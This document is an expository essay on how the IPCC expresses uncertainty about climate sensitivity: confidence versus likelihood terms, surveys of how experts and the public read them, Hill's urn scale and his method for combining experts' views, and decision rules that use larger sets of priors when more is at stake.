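Both sides can be tested on the most thorough attempt to combine the evidence on ECS, *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020). Steven Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate one distribution from knowledge of the physical processes, the historical record and evidence from past climates. Its 66% range was 2.6–3.9°C and its 90% range was 2.3–4.7°C.

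Harris quotes the team as acknowledging that this calculation used one starting distribution, assumed that the lines of evidence were independent and made no allowance for "unknown unknowns". The team therefore repeated it with other starting distributions and assumptions. Across these tests, the 66% range stayed within 2.3–4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0–5.7°C.

These results come close to the collection that Harris says authors lack. Each test produces a distribution based on the combined evidence, so the objection about partial evidence does not apply. One could put the main calculation in the smallest set and add the tests to form the next one. The statement that ECS has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 4.7°C would then hold only in the smaller set, while the same statement about 5.7°C would hold in both. This is the trade-off between precision and confidence that Bradley and colleagues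 defend. Calling one calculation the main one already ranks it, crudely, above the tests.

Harris has a good answer. Sherwood and colleagues ran the tests to see whether their result would change much, and did not try to rank the alternatives or attach words such as "medium confidence" to them. They also left other plausible ways to model each line of evidence for future work. The size of the outer set would therefore depend on which tests they happened to run.

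A later dispute shows how much the missing criterion can matter. The independent researcher Nic Lewis kept the basic framework of the 2020 synthesis but changed some of its methods and data. *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025), his response to critics, reports a 90% range of 1.55–3.2°C, with a median of 2.16°C. More than half of his probability lies below 2.5°C, which contradicts AR6's high-confidence finding that ECS has at least a 66% chance of being between 2.5 and 4°C. The main distribution from 2020 agrees with that finding.

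If a future author team admitted Lewis's distribution to its high-confidence set, it would have to withdraw that finding or lower its confidence in it. If the team excluded the distribution, it would need to explain why. The reason would presumably concern the physics, such as whether his choice of data is sound, which climate scientists are used to arguing about. A general theory of how to rank credences would not settle the question for them. The nested sets would at least show the consequences of the decision.

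AR6's very likely range, 2–5°C, is slightly wider than that of the 2020 synthesis. AR6 combined the lines of evidence more pragmatically, without a formal Bayesian calculation. Its range is compatible with both views of the probabilities, since someone who favours nested sets can see the extra width as precision given up for confidence, while a Bayesian can see a single distribution with more probability moved to the ends to allow for what the 2020 calculation left out.

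### What IPCC likelihoods measure in practice

Harris and her opponents mostly discuss what likelihoods should mean. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) looks at how IPCC authors calculate them and finds two kinds of statistics that answer different questions.

Bayesian statistics gives the probability of a hypothesis in light of the evidence, as AR5's figures for ECS do. Classical statistics describes how a method would perform over many repetitions. A classical 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 90% of the time in the long run, which is not the same as a 90% probability that this particular interval contains it. (This use of "confidence" is unrelated to the IPCC's confidence scale.) AR5 explains that calling it very likely that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the observed warming means that a classical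 test rejects the opposite hypothesis at the 10% level. As far as Dethier can tell, most of AR5's likelihoods for physical science are classical.

Sometimes one likelihood mixes the two. For the warming that humans caused by 2010–2019, AR6 drew on three studies with these 90% ranges:

| Source | Warming caused by humans, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues (Bayesian) | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues (classical) | 0.92–1.30°C |
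| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22°C |
| AR6's "likely" range | 0.8–1.3°C |

AR6 took the smallest range that covers all three, in tenths of a degree, and called it "likely". AR5 says it used "likely" instead of "very likely" in a similar case to allow for uncertainties that the studies had missed. The resulting 66% is neither a credence that anyone calculated nor a long-run frequency.

Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is only a score between 0 and 1 for how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best method available. He warns against putting such scores into a decision calculation "except with extreme care". This is a serious problem for Bradley and colleagues. In the flood example, the town multiplied its loss of 100 by the probability of a flood. If "unlikely" stands for a compatibility score, multiplying the loss by 0.33 does not give an expected utility,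 and using a nested set of scores does not fix this.

The objection can be met case by case. With plenty of data and a fairly neutral starting distribution, classical and Bayesian ranges are often nearly the same, and Dethier leaves open whether IPCC likelihoods are close enough to credences for a given purpose. A policymaker could also adopt the IPCC's ranges as limits on her own credences because she trusts its authors' judgment more than her own. The priors would then stand for beliefs she is prepared to act on, and it would not matter that no IPCC author holds them. But she would be responsible for that step. She would have most reason to hesitate over small probabilities of very bad outcomes, where the choice of statistical method can matter most.

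Dethier also suggests that authors lower the likelihood when they know a missing factor would weaken the result, and lower the confidence when they don't know which way it would push the result. Confidence then describes how much they trust the method. Authors can still have more confidence in a less precise result, just as a kitchen scale that can't be trusted to the gram may be reliable to the nearest fifty grams.

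### Outcomes that no prior covers

All these readings assume a fixed list of possible outcomes. An outcome missing from the list gets no probability in any set. Moving to a higher confidence level does not change this, because the larger sets only add new ways of dividing the probability among the same outcomes.

For ECS the list looks complete, since it can include every temperature, but surprises may come from what ECS leaves out. Estimates of ECS often assume that the feedbacks that amplify or dampen warming have a constant strength, though Harris notes that, according to AR6, their strength can vary with the pattern of warming. A planner could have the right probabilities for ECS and still be surprised by what happens to a particular region or ice sheet.

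Defining outcomes broadly avoids some gaps. Helgeson and colleagues give the example of two outcomes for a monsoon, one in which it arrives early or at about the usual time and one in which it arrives much later. Together these cover nearly every possible arrival date. A more general remedy is to add an outcome called "something else" and give it a wide range of probabilities. But calculating expected utility also requires a number for how bad "something else" would be, and nobody can supply one for an event they have not thought of.

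Joel Katzav and colleagues reach a more radical conclusion in *On the Appropriate and Inappropriate Uses of Probability Distributions in Climate Projections* (2021), arguing that the theory and evidence available in climate science largely rule out using a probability distribution to represent uncertainty about future climate. They consider using sets of probabilities instead, but prefer to report which outcomes are possible given current knowledge, without saying how probable those outcomes are. Dethier accepts that climate probabilities are imperfect guides to how uncertain people should be, but finds Katzav and colleagues' argument too pessimistic.

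Under their approach, a planner can no longer distinguish a 1% chance from a 30% chance, even where scientists can. That would discard a great deal of knowledge about ECS, but it might discard very little about a possible ice sheet collapse. The two approaches coincide if the very-high-confidence set contains every possible prior, because a decision maker who relies on that set then learns only which outcomes are possible.

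Such a list is only useful if it includes the poorly understood outcomes, and IPCC summaries tend to leave those out. A review of six AR6 reports found 219 major gaps in knowledge about the deep ocean, half of them about marine life. The review argues that the IPCC's uncertainty language leads its summaries to favour more certain findings, which hides potentially significant risks. Nested sets built from the summaries would leave out the same outcomes at every confidence level.

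## Whether "high confidence" means the same to different authors and readers

A planner who groups a rainfall finding with a sea-level finding because both are rated "high confidence" assumes that two separate author teams applied the same standard, and that she understands the term as they do. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions by counting such terms in IPCC reports, interviewing authors, and asking experts and the public what the terms mean to them.

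### How authors choose the terms

In a 2017 paper, Katharine Mach and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in the fourth and fifth assessments. Authors used more of these terms over time and favoured confidence over likelihood, and their summaries for policymakers contained fewer low-certainty findings. Working Group I, which covers physical science, used likelihood more than the groups on impacts and mitigation, partly because its models produce numbers. But the paper also found that some choices, such as whether to write "robust evidence, high agreement" or to give a confidence level, followed somewhat arbitrary habits of working groups and disciplines.

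The IPCC's special reports of 2018 and 2019 continued the trend. In their summaries, confidence terms made up 79% of the uncertainty terms for the report on 1.5°C of warming, 94% for the report on land, and over 98% for the report on the oceans and ice. In the 1.5°C report, 71% of the likelihood terms came from a single chapter, whose team included 42% of the report's Working Group I authors. How a finding is labelled therefore depends partly on who wrote the chapter.

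Interviews with two members of the IPCC Bureau and twelve authors who worked on the land and ocean reports revealed two disagreements about what the terms mean. The first is about how evidence and agreement lead to a confidence level. Most interviewees treated this step almost as a lookup, in which medium evidence and medium agreement give medium confidence. Two thought that an author who writes "high confidence" personally stands behind the finding, while "robust evidence" only describes the literature. An author who takes this view might call the evidence robust but not assign high confidence, perhaps because she suspects that all the studies share a flaw.

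The other disagreement is about how confidence relates to likelihood. In 2017, the philosopher Nicolas Wüthrich had already found two readings in IPCC reports. On the first, both scales measure how much to trust a finding, so "very likely" and "very high confidence" are roughly equivalent, and authors use likelihood when they have numbers. On the second, likelihood is the result of a study or model, and confidence is the authors' judgement of whether the finding holds. Most of the authors interviewed took the second view, but one described the two scales as practically interchangeable. An author who thinks so has no clear use for a phrase like "likely, medium confidence", because it would rate the same thing twice.

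Working conditions also affect how authors rate confidence. Most do IPCC work on top of their regular jobs, and some teams add the uncertainty terms late, once they know which findings will go into the summary. Teams also commonly merge several findings from a chapter into one broader finding with a new rating. On the nested-set model, whatever follows from two findings that each have high confidence should have high confidence too, but a team that rates the merged finding afresh may well choose medium. A planner who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the team found a reason for doubt or used the scale differently.

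Authors may also share a standard that is too strict. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) reports a study's conclusion, based on IPCC wording, that the panel's uncertainty language is overly conservative. Wording alone is weak evidence for this, since "medium confidence" is the right label for a finding with middling support. Showing that authors are too cautious would require comparing their ratings with the underlying research, or with how well the findings held up later.

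### Two proposals for more consistent reports

One remedy is to give authors a stricter procedure, which should lead different teams to the same rating more often. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that others cannot replicate. The preprint recommends that authors base their ratings on systematic reviews, in which researchers follow stated rules to find and assess all the studies on a question. It also offers intermediate steps for topics without such a review.

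The procedure is for quantitative studies of policies already in force, such as a carbon tax, where researchers can measure the effect on emissions. It would not help much with ECS, where authors have to weigh physical theory against records of ancient climates. It also would not show that high confidence in the effect of a tax is as strong as high confidence in a temperature range.

Mach and colleagues proposed a simpler system, in which authors would prefer to report only a likelihood when they can quantify the uncertainty. Reporting only a likelihood would give readers one scale to learn instead of two, and would let authors who doubted a model say "likely" where its output alone suggested "very likely". In AR6, the IPCC reproduced Mach and colleagues' diagram of the assessment process but kept both the confidence and likelihood scales.

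But reporting only likelihoods would remove information that the nested sets depend on. AR6's medium-confidence limit of 10% on the chance that ECS exceeds 5°C would either appear without its confidence level or be replaced by the high-confidence limit, which can be as high as 34%. A decision maker with little at stake might have been content with the lower limit. Reporting only likelihoods also wouldn't by itself make the reports comparable, because each team would still have to decide how much support a range needs before publishing it. Teams with different standards would produce ranges that look alike but rest on different amounts of evidence, and readers would no longer have a confidence level to alert them to the difference.

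### How experts and the public read the terms

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022, *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*) surveyed researchers contributing to AR6 and its special reports. In 2018, 346 of them opened the online survey, though many skipped questions. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the IPCC's guidance on confidence, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers.

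In one task, the experts assigned confidence levels to seven combinations of evidence and agreement. As the guidance intends, they gave higher confidence when evidence and agreement were stronger. They gave evidence slightly more weight than agreement, and engineers' ratings depended on evidence more than earth scientists' did. The guidance tells authors not to give a confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% of the experts declined to give one in that case.

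The survey task was easier than writing a report because the survey had already described the evidence as low, medium or robust. In an actual assessment, authors first have to decide which description fits the studies. Two teams could therefore agree on how to turn these descriptions into confidence levels and still rate the same literature differently, and the survey does not measure that difference.

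The experts also estimated the range of probabilities that four phrases convey. They saw each phrase twice, once on its own and once in a sentence from an IPCC report, such as one about the collapse of a major Atlantic current. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the range in the IPCC's guidance:

| Phrase | IPCC range | Answers inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
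| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

The test was so strict that an answer of 60–90% for "likely" would count as inaccurate, although the guidance says the edges of the ranges are fuzzy. The low percentages therefore overstate how badly experts misunderstood the terms. But the same rule applied at both confidence levels, so its strictness doesn't explain why accuracy fell by half or more when the phrase included "medium confidence".

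This is because the experts let the confidence level change the probability. With medium confidence, their ranges moved towards 50% and became about three percentage points wider. This is compatible with the work of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, who associate wider ranges with higher confidence, although Kause and colleagues see a conflict. Bradley and colleagues compare different ranges supported by the same evidence, while the survey compared different confidence levels attached to the same words. An expert who reads "very unlikely, medium confidence" as 5–20% may have already widened the range until she was confident enough to rely on it.

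If an expert reader widens a likelihood range because it has only medium confidence, and then passes on the wider range with the label "medium confidence", she counts the doubt twice. Another problem arises if authors also use lower confidence to mean a wider range. Suppose a team calls an outcome "likely" with medium confidence but would accept a probability as low as 55%. A medium-confidence set of priors that requires at least 66% is then too small, because it excludes priors that the team considers reasonable.

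Members of the public also interpret the likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities the terms conveyed in IPCC sentences. Respondents gave "very likely" a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers were closer to the official meaning when the sentences included the numerical range, as in "very likely (90–100%)".

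Kause and colleagues suggest that IPCC authors print the numbers next to the words. This is easy and should help with likelihood terms, but authors cannot do the same for confidence terms because the IPCC has defined no numerical range for "high confidence".

### Intelligence reports and decision makers

US intelligence agencies face the same difficulty. Hill notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council also rate confidence in words. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) requires analysts to separate the probability of an event from their confidence in the judgement, and forbids combining the two in one sentence. It defines "likely" as 55–80%, so an official who also reads IPCC reports has to remember that the word starts at 66% there.

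The ban on giving confidence and probability in the same sentence prevents statements such as "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", which a hurried reader might remember as "high" or as "unlikely". But anyone using the nested sets needs to know which probability statement the confidence refers to. An analyst can follow the rule and make this clear by giving the probability in one sentence and her confidence in that probability in the next. If she writes only that she has moderate confidence in the assessment as a whole, a reader cannot tell whether she doubts the probability, the facts behind it, or both.

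Ratings like these are worth making only if decision makers use them. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser studied whether they do, dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. In their first experiment, each part separately affected how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts.

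The results support Bradley and colleagues on one point, since professionals respond to information about confidence as well as to probabilities. They also suggest that a single rating hides important differences. The IPCC's "medium confidence" combines the first two parts and omits the third. An official who could wait a year before deciding would want to know whether new research was likely to change the estimate. If she had to decide now, she might care more about how far experts disagreed. A single rating would serve her poorly in either case, although authors could add a sentence explaining the basis for it.

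### Using an urn to compare confidence levels

In his 2019 paper, Hill proposes a way to check whether two people mean the same thing by a confidence level. He starts with how they can check this for probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob both think a flood is as probable as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red and 15 blue balls. They must then agree that the flood's probability is 25%, because each of them, knowing only what is in the urn, would give red that probability. This step relies on what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, which says, roughly, that someone who knows the chance of an event, and nothing else relevant, should give it a probability equal to that chance.

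For confidence, Hill uses an urn that also contains 20 balls, each red or blue, but nobody knows how many are red. Someone has drawn a ball 2*n* times, putting it back each time, and exactly half of the draws were red. The statement is always that the probability of red on the next draw is at least 0.4. Because the statement and the share of red draws stay the same, increasing *n* changes only the weight of evidence.

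Ann can now locate her own "high confidence" on this scale. She looks for the smallest *n* at which she would hold the statement with high confidence. In terms of the nested sets, if *L* is her high-confidence set, her score is

*n*(*L*) = the smallest *n* such that *p*(red after 2*n* draws) ≥ 0.4 for every *p* in *L*

Suppose Ann's answer is 10 and Bob's is 50. Bob uses "high confidence" for a stronger level than Ann does, so a reader should match Ann's "high" with whatever word Bob uses at 10. The scale only puts confidence levels in order. Hill's web tool can collect answers on this kind of scale.

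We can calculate how strongly the draws support the statement if we first treat every number of red balls from 0 to 20 as equally probable. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 0.4 if the urn contains 8 or more red balls, which is true of 13 of the 21 possibilities. Before any draws, the statement therefore has a probability of 13/21, or about 0.62.

Take *n* = 1, with one red ball and one blue. If the urn contains *k* red balls, the probability of this result is

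2 × (*k*/20) × (1 − *k*/20)

This is proportional to *k* × (20 − *k*). The sum over every *k* from 0 to 20 is 1,330, and the values from 8 upwards contribute 910 of that. The probability that the urn has at least 8 red balls is therefore 910/1,330, or about 0.68, so the two draws have hardly changed it.

With *n* = 10, the weight for each *k* is [*k* × (20 − *k*)]¹⁰, which favours an even mixture much more strongly. The same calculation gives about 0.88:

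| *n* | Draws | Red draws | Probability that the chance of red is at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 0.996 |

Ann and Bob can use Hill's scale without these probabilities, because they only have to compare their confidence with the urn at different values of *n*. But if the IPCC adopted the scale and set high confidence at *n* = 10, some readers would surely do the calculation and conclude that high confidence means 88%. That would bring back the numerical interpretation that the IPCC abandoned in 2010.

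### Whether the urn scale works for science

The scale depends on a principle that Hill models on Lewis's. If the only available information gives one probability statement objectively more weight of evidence than another, a rational person is more confident in the first. This is hard to dispute in the urn example, because nobody would be more confident after 2 draws than after 100 if half the balls drawn were red in both cases.

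The principle ensures that Ann and Bob put the urns in the same order, but not that they feel equally sure at *n* = 10. Bob may be harder to convince. Hill can answer that confidence levels have no meaning beyond such comparisons, so if Bob refuses to act on evidence that satisfies Ann, they differ in caution rather than confidence. This fits the rest of Hill's theory, which treats caution as a separate matter of values.

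Scientists may not be able to compare their evidence with draws from an urn. Evidence from an urn differs only in amount, but scientific evidence also differs in quality and variety, and experts may disagree about it. An author of a chapter on ECS might have to decide whether three independent reconstructions of past climates are stronger evidence than twenty model studies that share much of their code, and then choose a matching number of draws. Another author could read the same studies and choose a very different number.

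That disagreement would at least be visible. At present, both authors might write "medium confidence" and never discover that one meant *n* = 2 and the other *n* = 20. Once they compared their numbers, they could argue about whether the model studies were independent, which is a question for climate scientists. The scale is therefore more promising for detecting differences than for ensuring that everyone rates the evidence alike.

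The urn comparison is less suited to doubts about method. More draws from the urn always help, because everyone knows the balls stay the same and each draw is fair. In climate science, a hundred studies may share a mistaken assumption, and a hundred more will not correct it. An author who worries about this may find that no number of draws feels right. She could pick a low *n* to express her doubt, but a reader might then wrongly expect a few more studies to resolve it.

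Hill also leaves open whether different urn scales are always comparable. He mentions one account that makes them comparable by measuring weight of evidence with the kind of probability calculated in the table. Suppose a second scale uses the more precise statement that the chance of red is at least 0.45, which requires 9 or more red balls in the urn. That statement has a probability of about 0.76 after 10 red balls in 20 draws, and the original statement reaches the same probability after 3 red balls in 6 draws. On this account, *n* = 10 on the second scale therefore matches *n* = 3 on the first.

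Nothing comparable exists for most scientific findings, because there is no agreed starting distribution from which to calculate. Authors would have to make the comparison by judgement. Experiments could test whether they can do so consistently, for example by giving several teams the same studies and asking each for its *n*.

### Combining the nested sets of several experts

Comparable confidence levels also matter when a decision maker consults several experts who disagree. The usual method is to average their probabilities, with more weight for those who know more. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, shows what this can hide. He imagines a central bank committee with two members, Laura and Ray, who are considering a rise in interest rates. Their decision depends on whether the damage will be limited in both the labour market and the property market. Laura specialises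 in labour and Ray in property. Their probabilities of limited damage are as follows:

| Where damage is limited | Laura | Ray | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Property market | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both markets | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Laura and Ray each give a probability of 0.09 to limited damage in both markets, which is the number that matters for the decision, so any weighted average of their opinions is also 0.09. Giving Laura's opinion a weight of 80% raises the average probability of limited damage in the labour market to 0.74, but the probability for both markets stays at 0.09. Yet they agree only by accident. Laura expects trouble in the property market, Ray expects it in the labour market, and each thinks the other is badly wrong. If the committee trusted each of them on their own subject, it would give limited damage a probability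 of 0.9 in each market, and therefore at least 0.8 in both.

Averaging fails here because it gives each person a single weight for every subject. Giving Laura more weight improves the labour figure but makes the property figure worse. Hill instead combines the experts' nested sets rather than their best guesses. Each expert sets aside the beliefs she holds with least confidence until the rest are compatible with everyone else's. The principle, as Hill said in his 2025 talk, is that the more confident someone is in a belief, "the less willing she is to compromise on it".

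Suppose, in a simplified version, that there are only two confidence levels. Laura has low confidence in the numbers in her column as a whole, and high confidence only that the labour probability is at least 0.7. Ray also has low confidence in his column as a whole, and high confidence only that the property probability is at least 0.7. No prior agrees with both columns, so there is no consensus at low confidence. If Laura keeps her whole column while Ray keeps only his high-confidence belief, they still contradict each other about property. But some priors agree with both high-confidence beliefs, and all of these give limited damage in both markets a probability of at least 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The figure of 0.09 no longer applies because neither of them was very confident in it.

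The full method does this for every combination of confidence levels. For each prior, Hill takes the lowest level at which it enters Laura's sets and the lowest level at which it enters Ray's. Hill then combines the two into one group level, for example by taking their average or the higher of the two. Hill requires only that the group's level never falls when an individual's level rises. The priors with the lowest group level form the group's best estimate, and adding the others gives the larger sets around it.

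In Hill's own numerical case, confidence depends on how far a prior departs from an expert's best guess, and departures count for more on her own subject. Write *q*₁ for the probability of limited damage in the labour market and *q*₂ for the same probability in the property market. With a weight of 0.75 for an expert's own subject and 0.25 for the other, the levels are

Laura: 0.75 × (*q*₁ − 0.9)² + 0.25 × (*q*₂ − 0.1)²

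Ray: 0.25 × (*q*₁ − 0.1)² + 0.75 × (*q*₂ − 0.9)²

The average of the two is lowest when *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both 0.7, so each figure ends up closer to the specialist's view. Hill also includes a term for the probability of limited damage in both markets, but gives it a weight close to zero because neither expert specialises in it. The term only keeps that probability as close to 0.09 as the other two figures allow, and the closest they allow is 0.4. This is more than four times the result of averaging and could easily change the committee's decision.

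Hill proves that this method gives the ordinary weighted average if a departure of a given size lowers an expert's confidence by the same amount on every subject. Anyone who averages Laura's and Ray's probabilities therefore treats Laura as no more reliable on labour than on property, which the committee knows to be false.

The IPCC's confidence terms don't provide all the information this method needs. Averaging two confidence levels requires numbers, which the squared distances in the example provide but "medium" and "high" do not. Taking the higher of two levels requires only a ranking, but Laura and Ray must still use the same scale. If Ray says "high confidence" where Laura would say "medium", he will concede too little and the group's estimate will lean towards his.

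An expert could also gain influence by overstating her confidence. Hill lets the person combining the opinions use her own assessment of each expert's reliability on each subject instead of the experts' self-ratings. A committee chair could then give less weight to a colleague who is always certain. She would need to know the experts well, and the result would depend on her judgement as well as theirs. The urn scale could help her by showing that Ray's "high" begins at *n* = 3 and Laura's at *n* = 30, if both answer honestly.

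## A decision rule that uses larger sets when more is at stake

A decision maker with a family of nested sets still has to pick one. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) makes the choice of set depend on how important the decision is. The more the decision maker could lose, the more confidence she should require in a probability judgement before relying on it.

People sometimes seem to reason like this. In one of Hill's examples, an investor puts money into a company with a controversial new vaccine but refuses to let his daughter take it. He may hold the same opinion of the vaccine in both cases. He is confident enough in that opinion to risk his money on it, but not his daughter's health.

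Suppose a region can pay for protection against extreme warming. As with the town's flood barrier, protection lowers utility by 20 and prevents a loss of 100, but here the loss occurs only if ECS exceeds 5°C. The expected utility is −20 with protection, whatever the probabilities are, and −100 × *p* without it, where *p* is the probability that ECS exceeds 5°C.

### From the stakes to a set of priors

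Hill's rule has four steps. The region first measures the stakes of each option by its worst consequence, so the stakes of going without protection are 100. It then uses its cautiousness coefficient to find the confidence level it needs for those stakes. The coefficient is a function that someone has to choose for the region, and no scientific finding supplies it. Suppose the region requires medium confidence when it could lose up to 1,000, and high confidence when it could lose more.

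The third step is to take the set of priors for that confidence level. On Hill's reading of AR6, the chance that ECS exceeds 5°C is 0–10% with medium confidence and 0–34% with high confidence. The stakes are only 100, so the region uses the medium-confidence set.

Finally, the region applies a rule for choosing with a set of priors. Hill's main version uses the maxmin rule, which gives each option *f* the value

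*V*(*f*) = the lowest EU*ₚ*(*f*) for any prior *p* in *D*(σ(*f*))

Here σ(*f*) is the stakes of option *f*, *D* is the cautiousness coefficient, and EU*ₚ*(*f*) is the option's expected utility under prior *p*. The region chooses the option with the highest value.

The coefficient can take many forms, as long as higher stakes never lead to a smaller set. Two regions could accept the same findings with the same confidence and still use different sets, because one is more cautious.

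Engineers could follow the same steps with statistical confidence intervals. In another of Hill's examples, data on a reactor part give a 95% interval of 0.0002 to 0.0005 for its probability of failure, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. An engineer might plan for a failure probability of 0.0005 if the part were going into a smelting plant, and 0.00065 if it were going into a nuclear reactor, where failure would be much worse.

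### Three ways to choose with the set

With the medium-confidence set, the worst expected utility of going without protection is −10, which is better than the −20 from protection, so the maxmin rule rejects protection. If the region required high confidence, the worst expected utility of going without would be −34, and the rule would choose protection. The rule leaves the choice open only when two options tie, which would happen here if the highest probability in the set were exactly 20%.

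A common complaint about this rule is that it considers only the worst prior. The alpha rule also considers the best one:

*V*(*f*) = α × (lowest EU*ₚ*(*f*)) + (1 − α) × (highest EU*ₚ*(*f*))

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. A higher α means more caution, and α = 1 gives the maxmin rule. At high confidence, the expected utility of going without protection ranges from −34 to 0, so the alpha rule values that option at −34 × α. The region protects if this value is below −20, which happens when α is above about 0.59. At medium confidence the value is never below −10, so the region never protects. Like the maxmin rule, the alpha rule fails to decide only when options tie. But it gives the region two ways to express caution, the coefficient and α. A region that sets α at 0.5 will go without protection even if it requires high confidence.

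Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, develops a third version with the unanimity rule. The region prefers *f* to *g* if

EU*ₚ*(*f*) > EU*ₚ*(*g*) for every prior *p* in *D*(*f*, *g*)

This version assigns one level of stakes to the choice between the two options, so the region evaluates both with the same set of priors. At medium confidence, going without protection is better under every prior in the set. At high confidence, going without protection is better under priors that give extreme warming a chance below 20%, and protection is better under those that give it a chance above 20%, so the rule doesn't decide between them.

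| Rule | Medium confidence (0–10%) | High confidence (0–34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | No protection | Protection |
| Alpha | No protection | Protection if α exceeds about 0.59 |
| Unanimity | No protection | No verdict |

The region still has to act when the unanimity rule doesn't settle the choice, and Hill describes two strategies for doing so. A decision maker can respect her confidence by using only the beliefs that meet the required level. If the region did this by applying the maxmin rule to the high-confidence set, it would pay for protection. Or she can go on hunches and use all her beliefs, including those she holds with too little confidence for the stakes. The region would then use the medium-confidence set and go without protection. Hill compares the first strategy to that of a government that bases climate policy only on scientific certainties, and the second to that of an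 entrepreneur who trusts her gut feeling.

Another option, suggested by Truman Bewley, the economist who introduced the unanimity rule for sets of priors, is to keep the status quo unless every prior favours a change. If the region has no protection now, it would stay unprotected. Even when the rule does not choose between the options, the region's leaders learn that the findings held with high confidence do not settle the matter.

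These results depend on how one reads AR6. On the narrower reading, where at most 5% of the probability lies above the very likely range, the chance that ECS exceeds 5°C is at most 17% with high confidence. The worst expected loss from going without protection is then 17, less than the cost of protection, and all three rules reject protection at both confidence levels.

If the region demanded very high confidence, it would also have to deal with the gap in the published findings, which means the top of the range could be anywhere from about 35% to 100%. Wherever the top lies, the maxmin rule leads to protection and the unanimity rule doesn't settle the choice. But under the alpha rule, protection would require α to exceed 0.57 if the top is about 35%, and only 0.20 if it is 100%.

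### The same choice with larger payoffs

If every payoff is multiplied by a million, protection costs 20 million and prevents a loss of 100 million. A region that maximizes expected utility or always uses the same set of priors will make the same choice as before. For example, a region that applies the ordinary maxmin rule to the high-confidence set compares −34 million with −20 million and still chooses protection. Under Hill's rule, the stakes are now 100 million, above the region's limit of 1,000 for medium confidence. The region therefore switches to the high-confidence set and, under the maxmin version of the rule, now chooses protection instead of no protection.

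The payoffs are in utility, so the change doesn't come from the falling value of extra money. It doesn't come from the choice of units either. If the region recorded utility in hundredths, a loss of 100 would become 10,000, but the limit in its cautiousness coefficient would also rise, from 1,000 to 100,000.

Hill illustrates the appeal of such a switch with the example of a regional governor. Experts disagree somewhat about the chance that fumes from a proposed factory will reach nearby maize fields, but the governor considers 1 in 100,000 a representative upper limit and approves the factory. He then receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is as likely to reach other farms as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater. Under expected utility theory, he should approve both projects or neither. Hill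 thinks the governor could reasonably approve the factory and refuse the maize.

An obvious objection is that what someone believes about the wind should not depend on what the wind might carry. Hill agrees, and replies that the governor has the same beliefs in both cases. The governor has some confidence in the limit of 1 in 100,000, enough to decide about a factory but not about the maize. The stakes affect which of the nested sets he uses, but not the sets themselves.

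Hill also restates the governor's problem as a bet on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 of them are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A large bet pays $10 million if the next ball is blue and loses $1 billion if it is red. A small bet's payoffs are one thousandth as large.

| Number of red balls | Expected value of the large bet | Expected value of the small bet |
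|---|---|---|
| 10 (advisers' estimate) | +$9,989,900 | +$9,989.90 |
| 10,000 (known limit) | −$100,000 | −$100 |

If a governor relies on the advisers for the small bet but only on the known limit for the large one, he accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. He would not make both of those decisions if he used the same row of the table for both bets.

The rule does restrict how choices can change with the stakes. Someone who prefers a sure loss of $12.50 to a bet that might lose $50 must also prefer a sure loss of $250 to the same bet made twenty times larger. But she may refuse the large bet and accept the small one. Likewise, if the region pays for protection at the original scale, it must also pay when every payoff is a million times larger.

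Higher stakes do not always favour protection. Suppose the protection itself might cause damage of 200, with a probability of 0–1% at medium confidence and 0–10% at high confidence. At high confidence, the worst expected utility of protecting is −20 − 0.10 × 200 = −40, which is worse than the −34 for going without. A region using the maxmin rule would then refuse protection at both levels. The rule counts against any option whose result depends on poorly supported probabilities, which can include protective measures.

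With only a few confidence levels, the switch is also abrupt. If the region could lose 1,000, it would calculate a worst expected loss of 100 from going without protection, but if it could lose 1,001, it would calculate about 340. The 2013 version of the theory avoids such jumps by assuming that the sets grow continuously, which they can't do with the IPCC's five levels. Hill's 2019 paper drops this assumption, so the theory now allows for the IPCC's scale and the jumps it produces.

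### How to measure the stakes

The worst consequence is one possible measure of the stakes. Hill also lists the best consequence, the expected size of losses beyond some limit, and the largest difference the choice could make in any one state of the world. He treats each measure as producing a different decision rule and does not say which is right.

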